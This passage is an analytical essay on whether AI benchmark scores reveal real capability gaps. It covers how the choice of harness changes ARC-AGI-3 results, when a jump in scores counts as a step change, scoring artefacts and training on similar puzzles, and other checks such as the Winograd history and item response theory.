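OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but neither setting gives the model any information about the games. The model still had to discover the rules, work out the goal and choose every move. The experiment therefore removed an incidental demand with little risk of doing part of the task for the model, which makes the remaining failures better evidence of a gap. Even with the new settings, the model scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester on these games.

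A few days earlier, Anthropic's Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with this score and with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both comparisons mix scores from the two sets of games. The right baseline for the 38.3% is 13.3%, and OpenAI reported no score comparable to Opus 5's 30.2%.

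In a reply reported in the same article, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to everyone who uses a company's programming interface. He said that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

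### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. It called the plain harness "Standard" and added a "Provider Adapter", which uses the memory features that a model's developer has built for it. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

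| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Across effort settings, the score varied by 45 points with the standard harness but barely changed with the adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its thoughts after each move has to work out the game again every time, and does this better when it thinks for longer. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best run with the standard harness.

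The bottom row is the most puzzling because, with the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A model that does not reason privately may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, the no-effort setting would have left more of Astra's earlier reasoning available to it. But ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so chance may explain some of the difference.

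Retaining private reasoning does not seem to fully explain the adapter's effect. In the same row, the adapter raised the model's score from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though the model should have had little private reasoning to retain at this setting. Compaction, or something else about the adapter, probably accounts for most of that gain.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize does not specify which set of games these figures cover. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games they could win.

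Astra also handled the standard harness better than earlier models, partly because it took better notes. It invented a compact notation in which one line could give the turn number, the player's position and facing direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. Other models had done something similar, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

### Separating the model from the harness

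Later models show the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released in December, gives scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with both harnesses. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's own list of results shows Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness. This figure must come from a different test, presumably with the adapter.

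The table shows the best score for each model, and a dash marks a missing score. The last column combines OpenAI's July experiment with the official adapter runs because both used the developer's own memory features.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (old prompt) | Semi-private | 0.43% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (old prompt) | Semi-private | 0.18% | — |
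| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semi-private | 1.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Public | 4.9% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |

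When GPT-6 Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The technology news site TNW had made the same comparison and corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. That is still a very large rise, although whether it is a step change depends on the earlier trend.

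How much of the 92-point gap between 7.8% and 99.9% is due to the new model, and how much to the harness, depends on which is changed first. Changing the model first adds 55 points, and changing the harness then adds 37. On the public games, the memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. If they had done the same on the semi-private games, it would have scored about 22%. Changing the harness first would then have added only 14 points, and changing the model another 78. The missing score for GPT-5.6 Sol with the adapter would show whether these estimates are right, but the split would still depend on the order, because the harness helps one model more than the other.

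That score is probably missing because the adapter did not exist in July. ARC Prize's announcement called the adapter "new", as quoted in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Opus 5 also lacks ARC-AGI-3 scores at other effort levels. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the organization tested it only at high effort because it had little time.

Other developers' results suggest that Opus 5 would also have scored much higher with better memory. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness and finished every level with it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same result with a general-purpose harness. Both presumably used the public games, since outsiders do not have the others, so their scores do not belong in the empty cell.

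Some scores are missing for reasons unrelated to ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Fable 5 came out in June, ARC Prize at first declined to run its official tests because Anthropic's terms required the company to keep the data it received, including the private test questions. The list of results still has no ARC-AGI-3 score for that model.

### Did the standard harness stay the same?

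The comparison of 62.7% with 7.8% also assumes that the standard harness did not change between July and September. The new prompt dates from 1 June, so both models should have received it. ARC Prize's report on Astra mentions no later change. It describes the standard harness as letting a model carry its chosen notes "throughout the environment", meaning the whole game. OpenAI said in July that the harness deleted old messages, along with any notes in them. The two descriptions are compatible if a model copies its important notes into each new reply, but the harness may have changed.

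Spending limits may have differed too. In June, after the test of Opus 4.8 exceeded its $10,000 limit, ARC Prize announced a fixed maximum cost per game. Its testing policy still limits each run to $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still states that it shows only systems that cost less than that. But each of Astra's runs in September cost more than $17,000. If the limit cut short some of GPT-5.6 Sol's games but none of Astra's, the comparison is slightly unfair to the older model. This is unlikely to explain much of the 55-point difference.

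### Which of the May failures could lost memory explain?

ARC Prize published its three failure patterns more than two months before OpenAI explained how much information the harness discarded. Some of the failures that ARC Prize attributed to the models' reasoning may have occurred because the models no longer had that information.

ARC Prize's description of GPT-5.5 is the most doubtful. GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect and then started wondering about Tetris again, as a player would if it had to work out the game from scratch on every move. ARC Prize attributed this to difficulty compressing observations into a theory, but a model could also behave this way if it formed a good theory and then lost it. The analysis mode makes this harder to judge because it encouraged GPT-5.5 to write down more of its thinking than the standard test did, and the harness may have preserved some of that.

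Lost memory could also explain some of the cases in which a model won a level without learning the game. In ar25, Opus 4.7 identified the mirrored movement by step 4 and another rule at step 227, but then began inventing rules. By step 227, the harness would have deleted the opening screens. Opus 4.8 later had a similar problem on the fourth level of another game, dc22, where it went through five contradictory theories in about 490 moves and made repeated runs of identical clicks. A model could easily do this after losing the record of what had already failed.

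In ka59, however, Opus 4.7 carried a false belief about clicking from one level to the next. Better memory might have made this worse by preserving the reasoning behind the mistake.

Lost memory doesn't explain the failure in cd82 either. Opus 4.7 saw the container rotate and the paint pour within its first six steps, before the harness had deleted anything. The discarded private reasoning could have included a half-formed plan, but the model could still see both moves and their effects on the screen. Its failure to combine them looks like a real weakness in figuring out how a game works.

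A model's first impressions are also hard to attribute to the harness. A model that mistakes the game ls20 for Breakout at the start has nothing to forget yet. Lost memory could explain why it returned to the idea after seeing evidence against it, because it might no longer have had that evidence.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Claude, because OpenAI tested only its own model. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. Opus 4.7 also wrote notes in its replies while GPT-5.5 did not, so forgetting was probably a bigger problem for GPT-5.5.

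Other results show that models needed more than memory. In May, ARC Prize tested OpenClaw, an agent program, on the public games with tools for memory and running code, and it scored only 5.2%. But Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra reached 30.2% and 62.7% on the harder semi-private games with the standard harness. The models themselves must have improved, whether in reasoning about the games or in taking notes.

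Conclusions drawn from a model's reasoning may also be unreliable. In May, ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.7 recognised the mirrored movement in ar25 almost immediately. In June, comparing it with Opus 4.8, ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.7 had needed 136 moves of trial and error to finish the same level and had never put the rule into words. Both statements may be true of different runs, but then a reader who saw only one run would get a very different idea of what the model could understand from a reader who saw only the other.

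### The argument over the right harness

ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to win these games through a plain interface. Everything a model needs is on the screen, and it can write down anything it may need later. A person starting a new job may likewise have to work without ideal tools. The standard harness is also the same for every company's model, whereas the adapter relies on reasoning that the company hides even from the testers.

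OpenAI replies that a test always measures a model together with its settings, so testers should choose the settings people use. It trained its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and they run that way in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. OpenAI also cites an earlier benchmark on which a generic harness discarded its models' reasoning and lowered their scores.

ARC Prize's policy is to give people and models the same procedure. Its human testers in San Francisco could remember their thoughts and plans from one move to the next, so the adapter comes closer to the human conditions in this respect. It may also go beyond them, since a person cannot recall every earlier thought word for word. The Duke-style harness that ARC Prize tried with Astra goes further because it lets the model write programs. ARC Prize therefore treats those results as the combined performance of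 the model and its tools, noting that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

ARC Prize's original objection to harnesses does not apply to the adapter either. It feared that engineers would build knowledge of the games into the software and that the gains would vanish on new games. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no such knowledge, and they raised Astra's score on 55 games that its developers were not supposed to have seen. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would become part of the services AI companies sell, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

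The entries in the 2026 competition are harder to classify. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open model on a single graphics card. The agent writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files that remain available after its context window fills up. This is a general remedy for forgetting, but the developers built and tuned the whole system for this competition. The score is good evidence that a modest model with careful engineering can play the games, but it is much less clear how well the same model would do in a setting that nobody had prepared it for.

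The right harness depends on the claim. A failure with the adapter is stronger evidence that a model cannot explore a new game and learn its rules, because it is less likely that the model failed because the test made it forget. The standard harness suits claims about how well a model manages its own notes under a plain interface, a skill that matters in long projects. For someone choosing a product, the most relevant results come from the settings they will use.

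The choice of harness can change which company's model scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.7% with the adapter, if the Fable 5.2 figure comes from the adapter. ARC Prize now promises to publish and label results for the two harnesses separately. Its main results list still gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, so a reader can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.4%, for example, is a very good score with the standard harness or a rather low one with the adapter.

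## What a later jump in scores shows about the earlier failure

Even if the harness stays the same, a large rise in scores does not show why the earlier scores were low. The older models may have lacked an ability that the newer ones have. Test designers often favour this explanation because it implies that their test measured a real ability.

### The argument from hindsight

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed close to zero for years while language models grew much larger. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". ARC Prize later described GPT-6 Astra in similar terms.

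ARC Prize argued that earlier language models could retrieve and apply procedures they had learned, but could not combine them into a new one for an unfamiliar puzzle. It thought o3 could do this, probably by searching through many possible chains of thought. On this view, the earlier failures revealed a real gap, which closed when reasoning models arrived. ARC Prize (2025) later wrote that the benchmark had "pinpointed" the arrival of these models, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the only benchmark at the time to do so precisely.

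The argument does rule out some explanations of the low scores. The puzzles had the same format and answer keys before and after the jump, so neither the format nor the answer keys can have made the puzzles impossible for a language model. But compared with earlier models, reasoning models used far more computation on each puzzle, could check their work, and may have copied out large grids more accurately. Any of these differences could have raised the score.

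According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This supports ARC Prize's hindsight argument, which would be weaker if ordinary language models had reached high scores just by getting bigger.

Another problem is that some systems with very little general ability score well. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, describes a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and one with 76,000 parameters that scored between 20% and 34%. GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs, but scored 5%. The benchmark therefore does not rank different kinds of system by general ability, though it might still rank language models that way.

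Software around the model could also make up for much of what it lacked. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that the highest score before o3 was 53%. The researcher Jeremy Berman got it by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model without extended reasoning, with a code interpreter and a program that repeatedly selected and modified the best solutions. ARC Prize could reply that Berman's software supplied the search that the model could not do alone. If so, the gap was real but much narrower than a general inability to reason.

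Scores on other tests also rose when reasoning models arrived. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on that year's AIME, an American mathematics contest, and that o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74%. This makes it more likely that GPT-4o really was weak at reasoning. It also undermines the claim that only ARC-AGI-1 could detect the change.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

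A score can jump even when the underlying ability improves steadily. In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues listed many tasks on which small language models scored at chance level and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these emergent abilities. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric often creates the jump.

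"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, both of which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Rescoring GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one turned the sudden jumps into gradual improvements. Scoring image-processing networks with an all-or-nothing metric also made them seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

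Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model must get every step right to score, and its errors are independent:

| Chance of getting each step right | Errors per 100 steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 12% |
| 98% | 2 | 67% |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 90% |

The first improvement, from 90% to 98% accuracy per step, raises the score by 55 points. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the first model lacked an ability that the second had, even though the first already got nine steps in ten right.

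Jason Wei, who had led the 2022 study, replied that people often care about the exact answer, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. This is a good reason to use an all-or-nothing metric, but it does not show that the underlying ability appeared suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gave a stronger reply by comparing models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, models stayed at chance level until their predictions reached a certain quality and then began to improve, even with a metric that gave partial credit.

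ARC-AGI-1 gives credit only for a completely correct grid, which could have made o3's improvement look larger and more sudden than it was. Kowatek gives o1's best score as 32%. If every puzzle took 20 equally difficult steps, the scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would correspond to about 14, 5.5 and 1.4 errors per 100 steps. The error rate would still have fallen tenfold from GPT-4o to o3 within a year, so the scoring cannot account for the whole improvement.

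The case for a metric-made jump is stronger on ARC-AGI-3. A player who fails a level cannot reach the later ones, which count most. Suppose every game has six levels, and a model plays as efficiently as people and has the same chance of clearing each level it reaches. The table shows what that chance would have to be to produce the official scores with the standard harness:

| Model | Score | Implied chance of clearing each level | Odds of clearing it |
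|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 8% | 0.08 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 20% | 0.25 to 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 47% | 0.9 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 74% | 2.8 to 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 90% | 8.5 to 1 |

The implied odds roughly triple from each model to the next, so Astra continues the earlier pattern. The assumptions are crude, because later levels are harder, games differ in length, and GPT-5.5 was tested with an older prompt. The calculation shows that a 55-point rise over GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with steady improvement, but it does not prove that the models improved steadily.

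If models did improve this steadily, the earlier near-zero scores made the capability gap look larger than it was, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have been clearing nearly half of the levels it reached.

### Training on similar puzzles

Models may also improve at a test because they have practised on puzzles like those in it. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the December version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, about 300 puzzles. This was not cheating, because the training set exists for developers to use and the 100 puzzles behind the official score were not public. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much of the rise came from this training.

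ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not train the version of o3 it released in April 2025 directly on ARC puzzles, though the model's training data probably included some from the web. This version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort, well below the preview's 75.7%. OpenAI had also adapted it for chat and images and given it less computation, so the lower scores cannot be attributed only to the lack of direct training on the puzzles. But 53% is still more than ten times GPT-4o's score, so direct training cannot account for most of the rise.

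Developers can train a model on far more than 300 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method in which a model invents puzzles in the style of the benchmark and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. They can repeat this until the model has practised on millions of puzzles. A new puzzle from the private set will then probably resemble several the model has already seen, so the model has much less to work out for itself.

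ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened to both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as rows of digits, with a prompt that did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still used ARC's colours for two of the digits, green for 3 and magenta for 6.

This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC puzzles, but much weaker evidence that practice on them raised its score, because a model could learn the colours from a few web pages about the benchmark.

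Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did a small experiment that bears more directly on the scores. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "@" for 3, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation tasks in each format:

| Benchmark | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
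| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual format. They may be right, but symbols could also be harder to process for other reasons, since characters such as "#" and "&" have special meanings in computer code. Shuffling the ten digits would be a better control because it would remove the familiar colour code but keep ordinary digits. Either way, GPT-5.2 kept more than 80% of its ARC-AGI-1 score with the symbols, so familiarity with the digits explains only a small part of its success.

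Annual competitions show how much developers can achieve by building systems for one benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 scored 24%, at $0.20 per task. The winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach that score, according to Vahdati and colleagues. Faisal reports that the best entry in 2026 scored 91.25%. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than ten times what the released o3 had scored on the benchmark's semi-private tasks. That difference does not show that the small network is better at reasoning in general.

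In their survey, Vahdati and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether higher scores reflect better reasoning or training aimed at the benchmark. They suggest checking whether success on one version carries over to the next. They report that all kinds of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and attribute this to a fundamental limitation in combining rules. However, ARC-AGI-2 is also harder for people, and the survey's own figures show a much smaller drop for the best models. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored above 90% on both.

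If practice on similar puzzles explains the jump, the earlier failure could still have revealed a real gap. People can solve many of these puzzles without special practice. A model that needs a million similar examples first may still lack the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule, even if it scores 95%, and in that case we should doubt the later success more than the earlier failure.

### Right answers from unintended rules

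Beger and colleagues also investigated whether models solve ARC-style puzzles the way the designers intended. They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked each model for both the output grid and the rule behind it, and compared the responses with answers and rules from people who had seen the puzzles as pictures.

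With medium reasoning effort, the models did well on text and terribly on images:

| Solver | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | — | 73% | — |

The researchers then sorted the rules into those that matched the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong. In one puzzle, the solver was supposed to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead looked for the least common colours and picked the one with the second-smallest code number, which gave the right answer by coincidence.

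On text puzzles, with Python available, o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct answers. People did so for about 7% of theirs, but the researchers could not classify the rules people gave for another 19%. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%. That is unlikely, but the true difference could be much smaller than 20 points.

The comparison also mixes two formats. People saw colours, not the numbers that stand for them in the text version, so they could not use patterns in those numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they saw the numbers, but argue that this would not justify assuming that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction.

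Their data also give an estimate of how often a shortcut leads to a wrong grid. o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it gave an intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it gave an unintended rule that fitted the examples. A correct grid is therefore evidence of the intended rule, but many shortcuts also produce correct grids.

These results reduce o3's jump but do not eliminate it. o3 produced both a correct grid and an intended rule for about 55% of the puzzles. The equivalent figure for people is between 54% and 68%, depending on how the unclassified rules are counted. Beger and colleagues report that GPT-4o, which cannot reason at length, produced far fewer correct grids than o3. If o3's rules reflect how it solved the puzzles, it had gained much of the intended ability, though less than its raw score suggested.

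The models' stated rules matched the grids in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. But when the researchers ran a sample of puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of them. The percentages for each category therefore describe a model's general habits better than its method on any particular puzzle.

The image scores underestimate how often the models understood the puzzles, whereas the text scores overestimate it. With Python available, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the image puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Gemini gave the intended rule for 23.5% and the right grid for 5.8%.

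### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Models can pass a test without convincing its designers that they have the ability it was meant to measure. This happened with an older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. Each question tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

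In 2012, Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern argued that answering such questions requires common sense, and that a machine that answered them well would very probably be thinking. People find the questions easy. In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58% right, not far above chance. By 2019, language models trained on many similar questions scored above 90%.

Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023). They accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had acquired common sense. They concluded that the test had been a worse measure of common sense than its designers had hoped.

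There was independent evidence for this, so it was not just a case of moving the goalposts. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested popular language models without special training on such questions, and gave credit only when a model got both versions of a sentence right. The models did no better than chance, so some of the earlier success must have come from special training and from clues in the wording.

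The history of the Winograd challenge resembles that of ARC-AGI-1. Scores stayed low for years, then rose quickly with the arrival of large language models trained on huge amounts of text. By the hindsight argument, the test had measured something real, and in a sense it had, since those models were a major advance. But a jump that coincides with a new technique shows only that the test is sensitive to something the technique changed, which may not be the ability the designers meant to measure.

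### How the designers' forecasts turned out

Designers who understand why models fail should also be able to predict what will happen next, and a forecast that could easily have failed counts for more than an explanation they give afterwards. ARC Prize has made several:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Making models bigger, without new ideas, would not produce scores like o3's (December 2024) | Held as of March 2026, according to ARC Prize |
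| o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation (December 2024) | The released o3 scored below 3%, but it was a different model with less computation |
| A smart person would score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without training (December 2024) | Unclear, since the average tester scored about 60% |
| AI would soon compete with people on cost, then about $5 per puzzle (December 2024) | Held: Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.88 per puzzle |
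| The best general ideas from harnesses would become part of AI companies' services (March 2026) | Held for retained reasoning and compaction |
| AI would need many more moves than people, even in games it could win (before March 2026) | Failed: Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels |

The forecast about bigger models is the most impressive, because many researchers in the early 2020s expected larger models to keep improving at almost everything. It supports ARC Prize's view that GPT-4o lacked something that more training on text would not supply. The forecast for o3 on ARC-AGI-2 is less impressive, because ARC Prize had already seen early test results and a model can score below 30% for many reasons.

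The failed forecast about moves changes the explanation of the low March scores. ARC Prize revealed the forecast only after it had failed, but the scoring rule published in March shows how much ARC Prize valued efficiency. Models usually play efficiently once they understand a game, so they probably lost most of their points because they did not understand the games. The March scores were therefore weaker evidence of a separate efficiency gap than the designers had supposed.

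None of these forecasts gave a probability or said when models would pass a particular version. This makes it hard to judge ARC Prize's forecasts on how long a gap would last, the question that matters most to people who use its results to predict AI progress.

### Can anything refute the "residual gap"?

*ARC-AGI-3* states that the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence. It calls this gap "definitionally a moving target", which requires new versions as models improve. In July, Alberto wondered whether ARC-AGI-4 would send scores back to a fraction of a percent. If designers can replace every test that models pass with one that they fail, it seems that no result could show that the gap has closed.

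ARC Prize can reply that with each version it makes a separate claim that models can refute. In March, it claimed that the leading models could not explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and goal, and win efficiently. In September, it wrote that "Astra clears this bar", so it did not reinterpret the test to avoid the result. It had also warned at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove a model was AGI, so it did not add this caveat after Astra passed.

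The reply works for the claims about particular versions, but not for the broader claim that some gap remains. Passing one test cannot refute that claim, because a different test might still reveal a gap. In 2024, ARC Prize suggested what would refute it, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize could test this roughly by recording how hard such tasks are to find, and publishing how many designs it tried for each new benchmark and how many of them current models solved.

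The time models take to score well on each version gives a cruder indication. Models took about five years to score above 75% on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 within a year of the benchmark's release, and Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months when it could use its developer's memory features. These times suggest that tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI are becoming harder to find, or that developers are getting faster at preparing for them.

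According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to measure an "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas. Inferring the rule of a puzzle, learning a game and inventing something are different abilities, so failing ARC-AGI-4 would not show that models also lacked the abilities ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to measure. The designers will also need to show that ordinary people can pass, since inventing new ideas is hard for most people too.

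### When to call a jump a step change

To establish from test scores that a jump in ability is larger than the earlier trend predicts, researchers need to meet four conditions:

- They test the old and new models with the same settings, including the harness, the amount of computation and any special training.
- They have enough earlier results to estimate a trend, on a scale that does not itself create jumps.
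- They state how uncertain the scores are, and the jump is clearly larger than the uncertainty.
- At least one other measure of the same ability, with a different format, also rises unusually fast.

The rise from GPT-4o to o3 does not strictly meet the first condition. The o3 preview had trained on about 300 ARC puzzles and made at least six attempts at each task before giving its answers, or 1,024 in its more expensive run. The released o3 did not have that direct training, so its score of 53% is a safer figure to use, and it is still 48 points higher than GPT-4o's.

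Before reasoning models, scores rose only about five points in four years. Even the released o3 scored far above that trend. But o1 had already scored up to 32%, so the break came with reasoning models as a group, over two models and a few months. There are too few results to say whether o3 was a further step beyond o1.

The increase is much larger than the sampling error. With 100 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval around the preview's 75.7% runs from about 67% to 84%, while the interval around a score of 5% would reach only about 11%. Scores on other tests also rose, including o1's on the AIME. OpenAI reported that the o3 preview scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had exceeded 2%. Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the released model, which is lower but still a large increase. There is a good case that reasoning models brought a step change, though it was smaller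 and less specific to o3 than ARC Prize suggested in its announcement.

The case for Astra is weaker, although its score rose more. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called it a "meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published with the model. When both models use the standard harness, the settings are roughly the same, and the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, though impressive, is not a step change, mainly because it could be predicted from the earlier trend. Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30.2% in July, and when the scores are converted into rough odds of clearing a level, Astra is about where one would expect from the earlier models. Alberto noted in July that if the line on the chart continued, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year.

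ARC Prize's report on Astra gives no margin of error. Astra's official score comes from one run on 55 games. If scores on individual games had a standard deviation of 40 points, the margin would be about 11 points, far too small to explain the rise over GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

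A second measure is also hard to find. OpenAI reported near-perfect results on FrontierMath's hardest tier and ExploitBench, but these test mathematics and hacking more than learning an unfamiliar game. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 could not have risen much, because GPT-5.6 had already scored 92.5%. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts that Astra seems to be a real advance, but argues that the key question is how robust its ability is. The evidence supports a large improvement between July and September, but does not yet show that progress was faster than the existing trend.

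## Checking a gap against other evidence

People who have to act on a low score usually can't wait for results from the next models. In the meantime, researchers can check whether individual items are biased against models, whether other tests show the same gap, whether scores change when only the required ability changes, and whether the failure predicts failures outside the test.

### Items that are harder for one group

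Item response theory, the method from educational testing behind AdvScore, also helps researchers look for biased items. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The quantity a determines how sharply the item distinguishes stronger from weaker test takers. Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

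An item shows differential item functioning if test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose a person and a model both have an ability of 0, and the item's discrimination, a, is 1. If the item's difficulty is −1 for people and 2 for models, the person has a 73% chance of success and the model 12%, a gap of 61 percentage points.

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) provides a real example from a 21-question test of classical mechanics. GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer to the first question in 97% of runs, while 87% of 267 first-year students got it right. The researchers blame a quirk of the English translation. If GPT-5.2 understood the physics as well as the students did, the question was more than five units harder for the model than for them, compared with three in the invented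 example.

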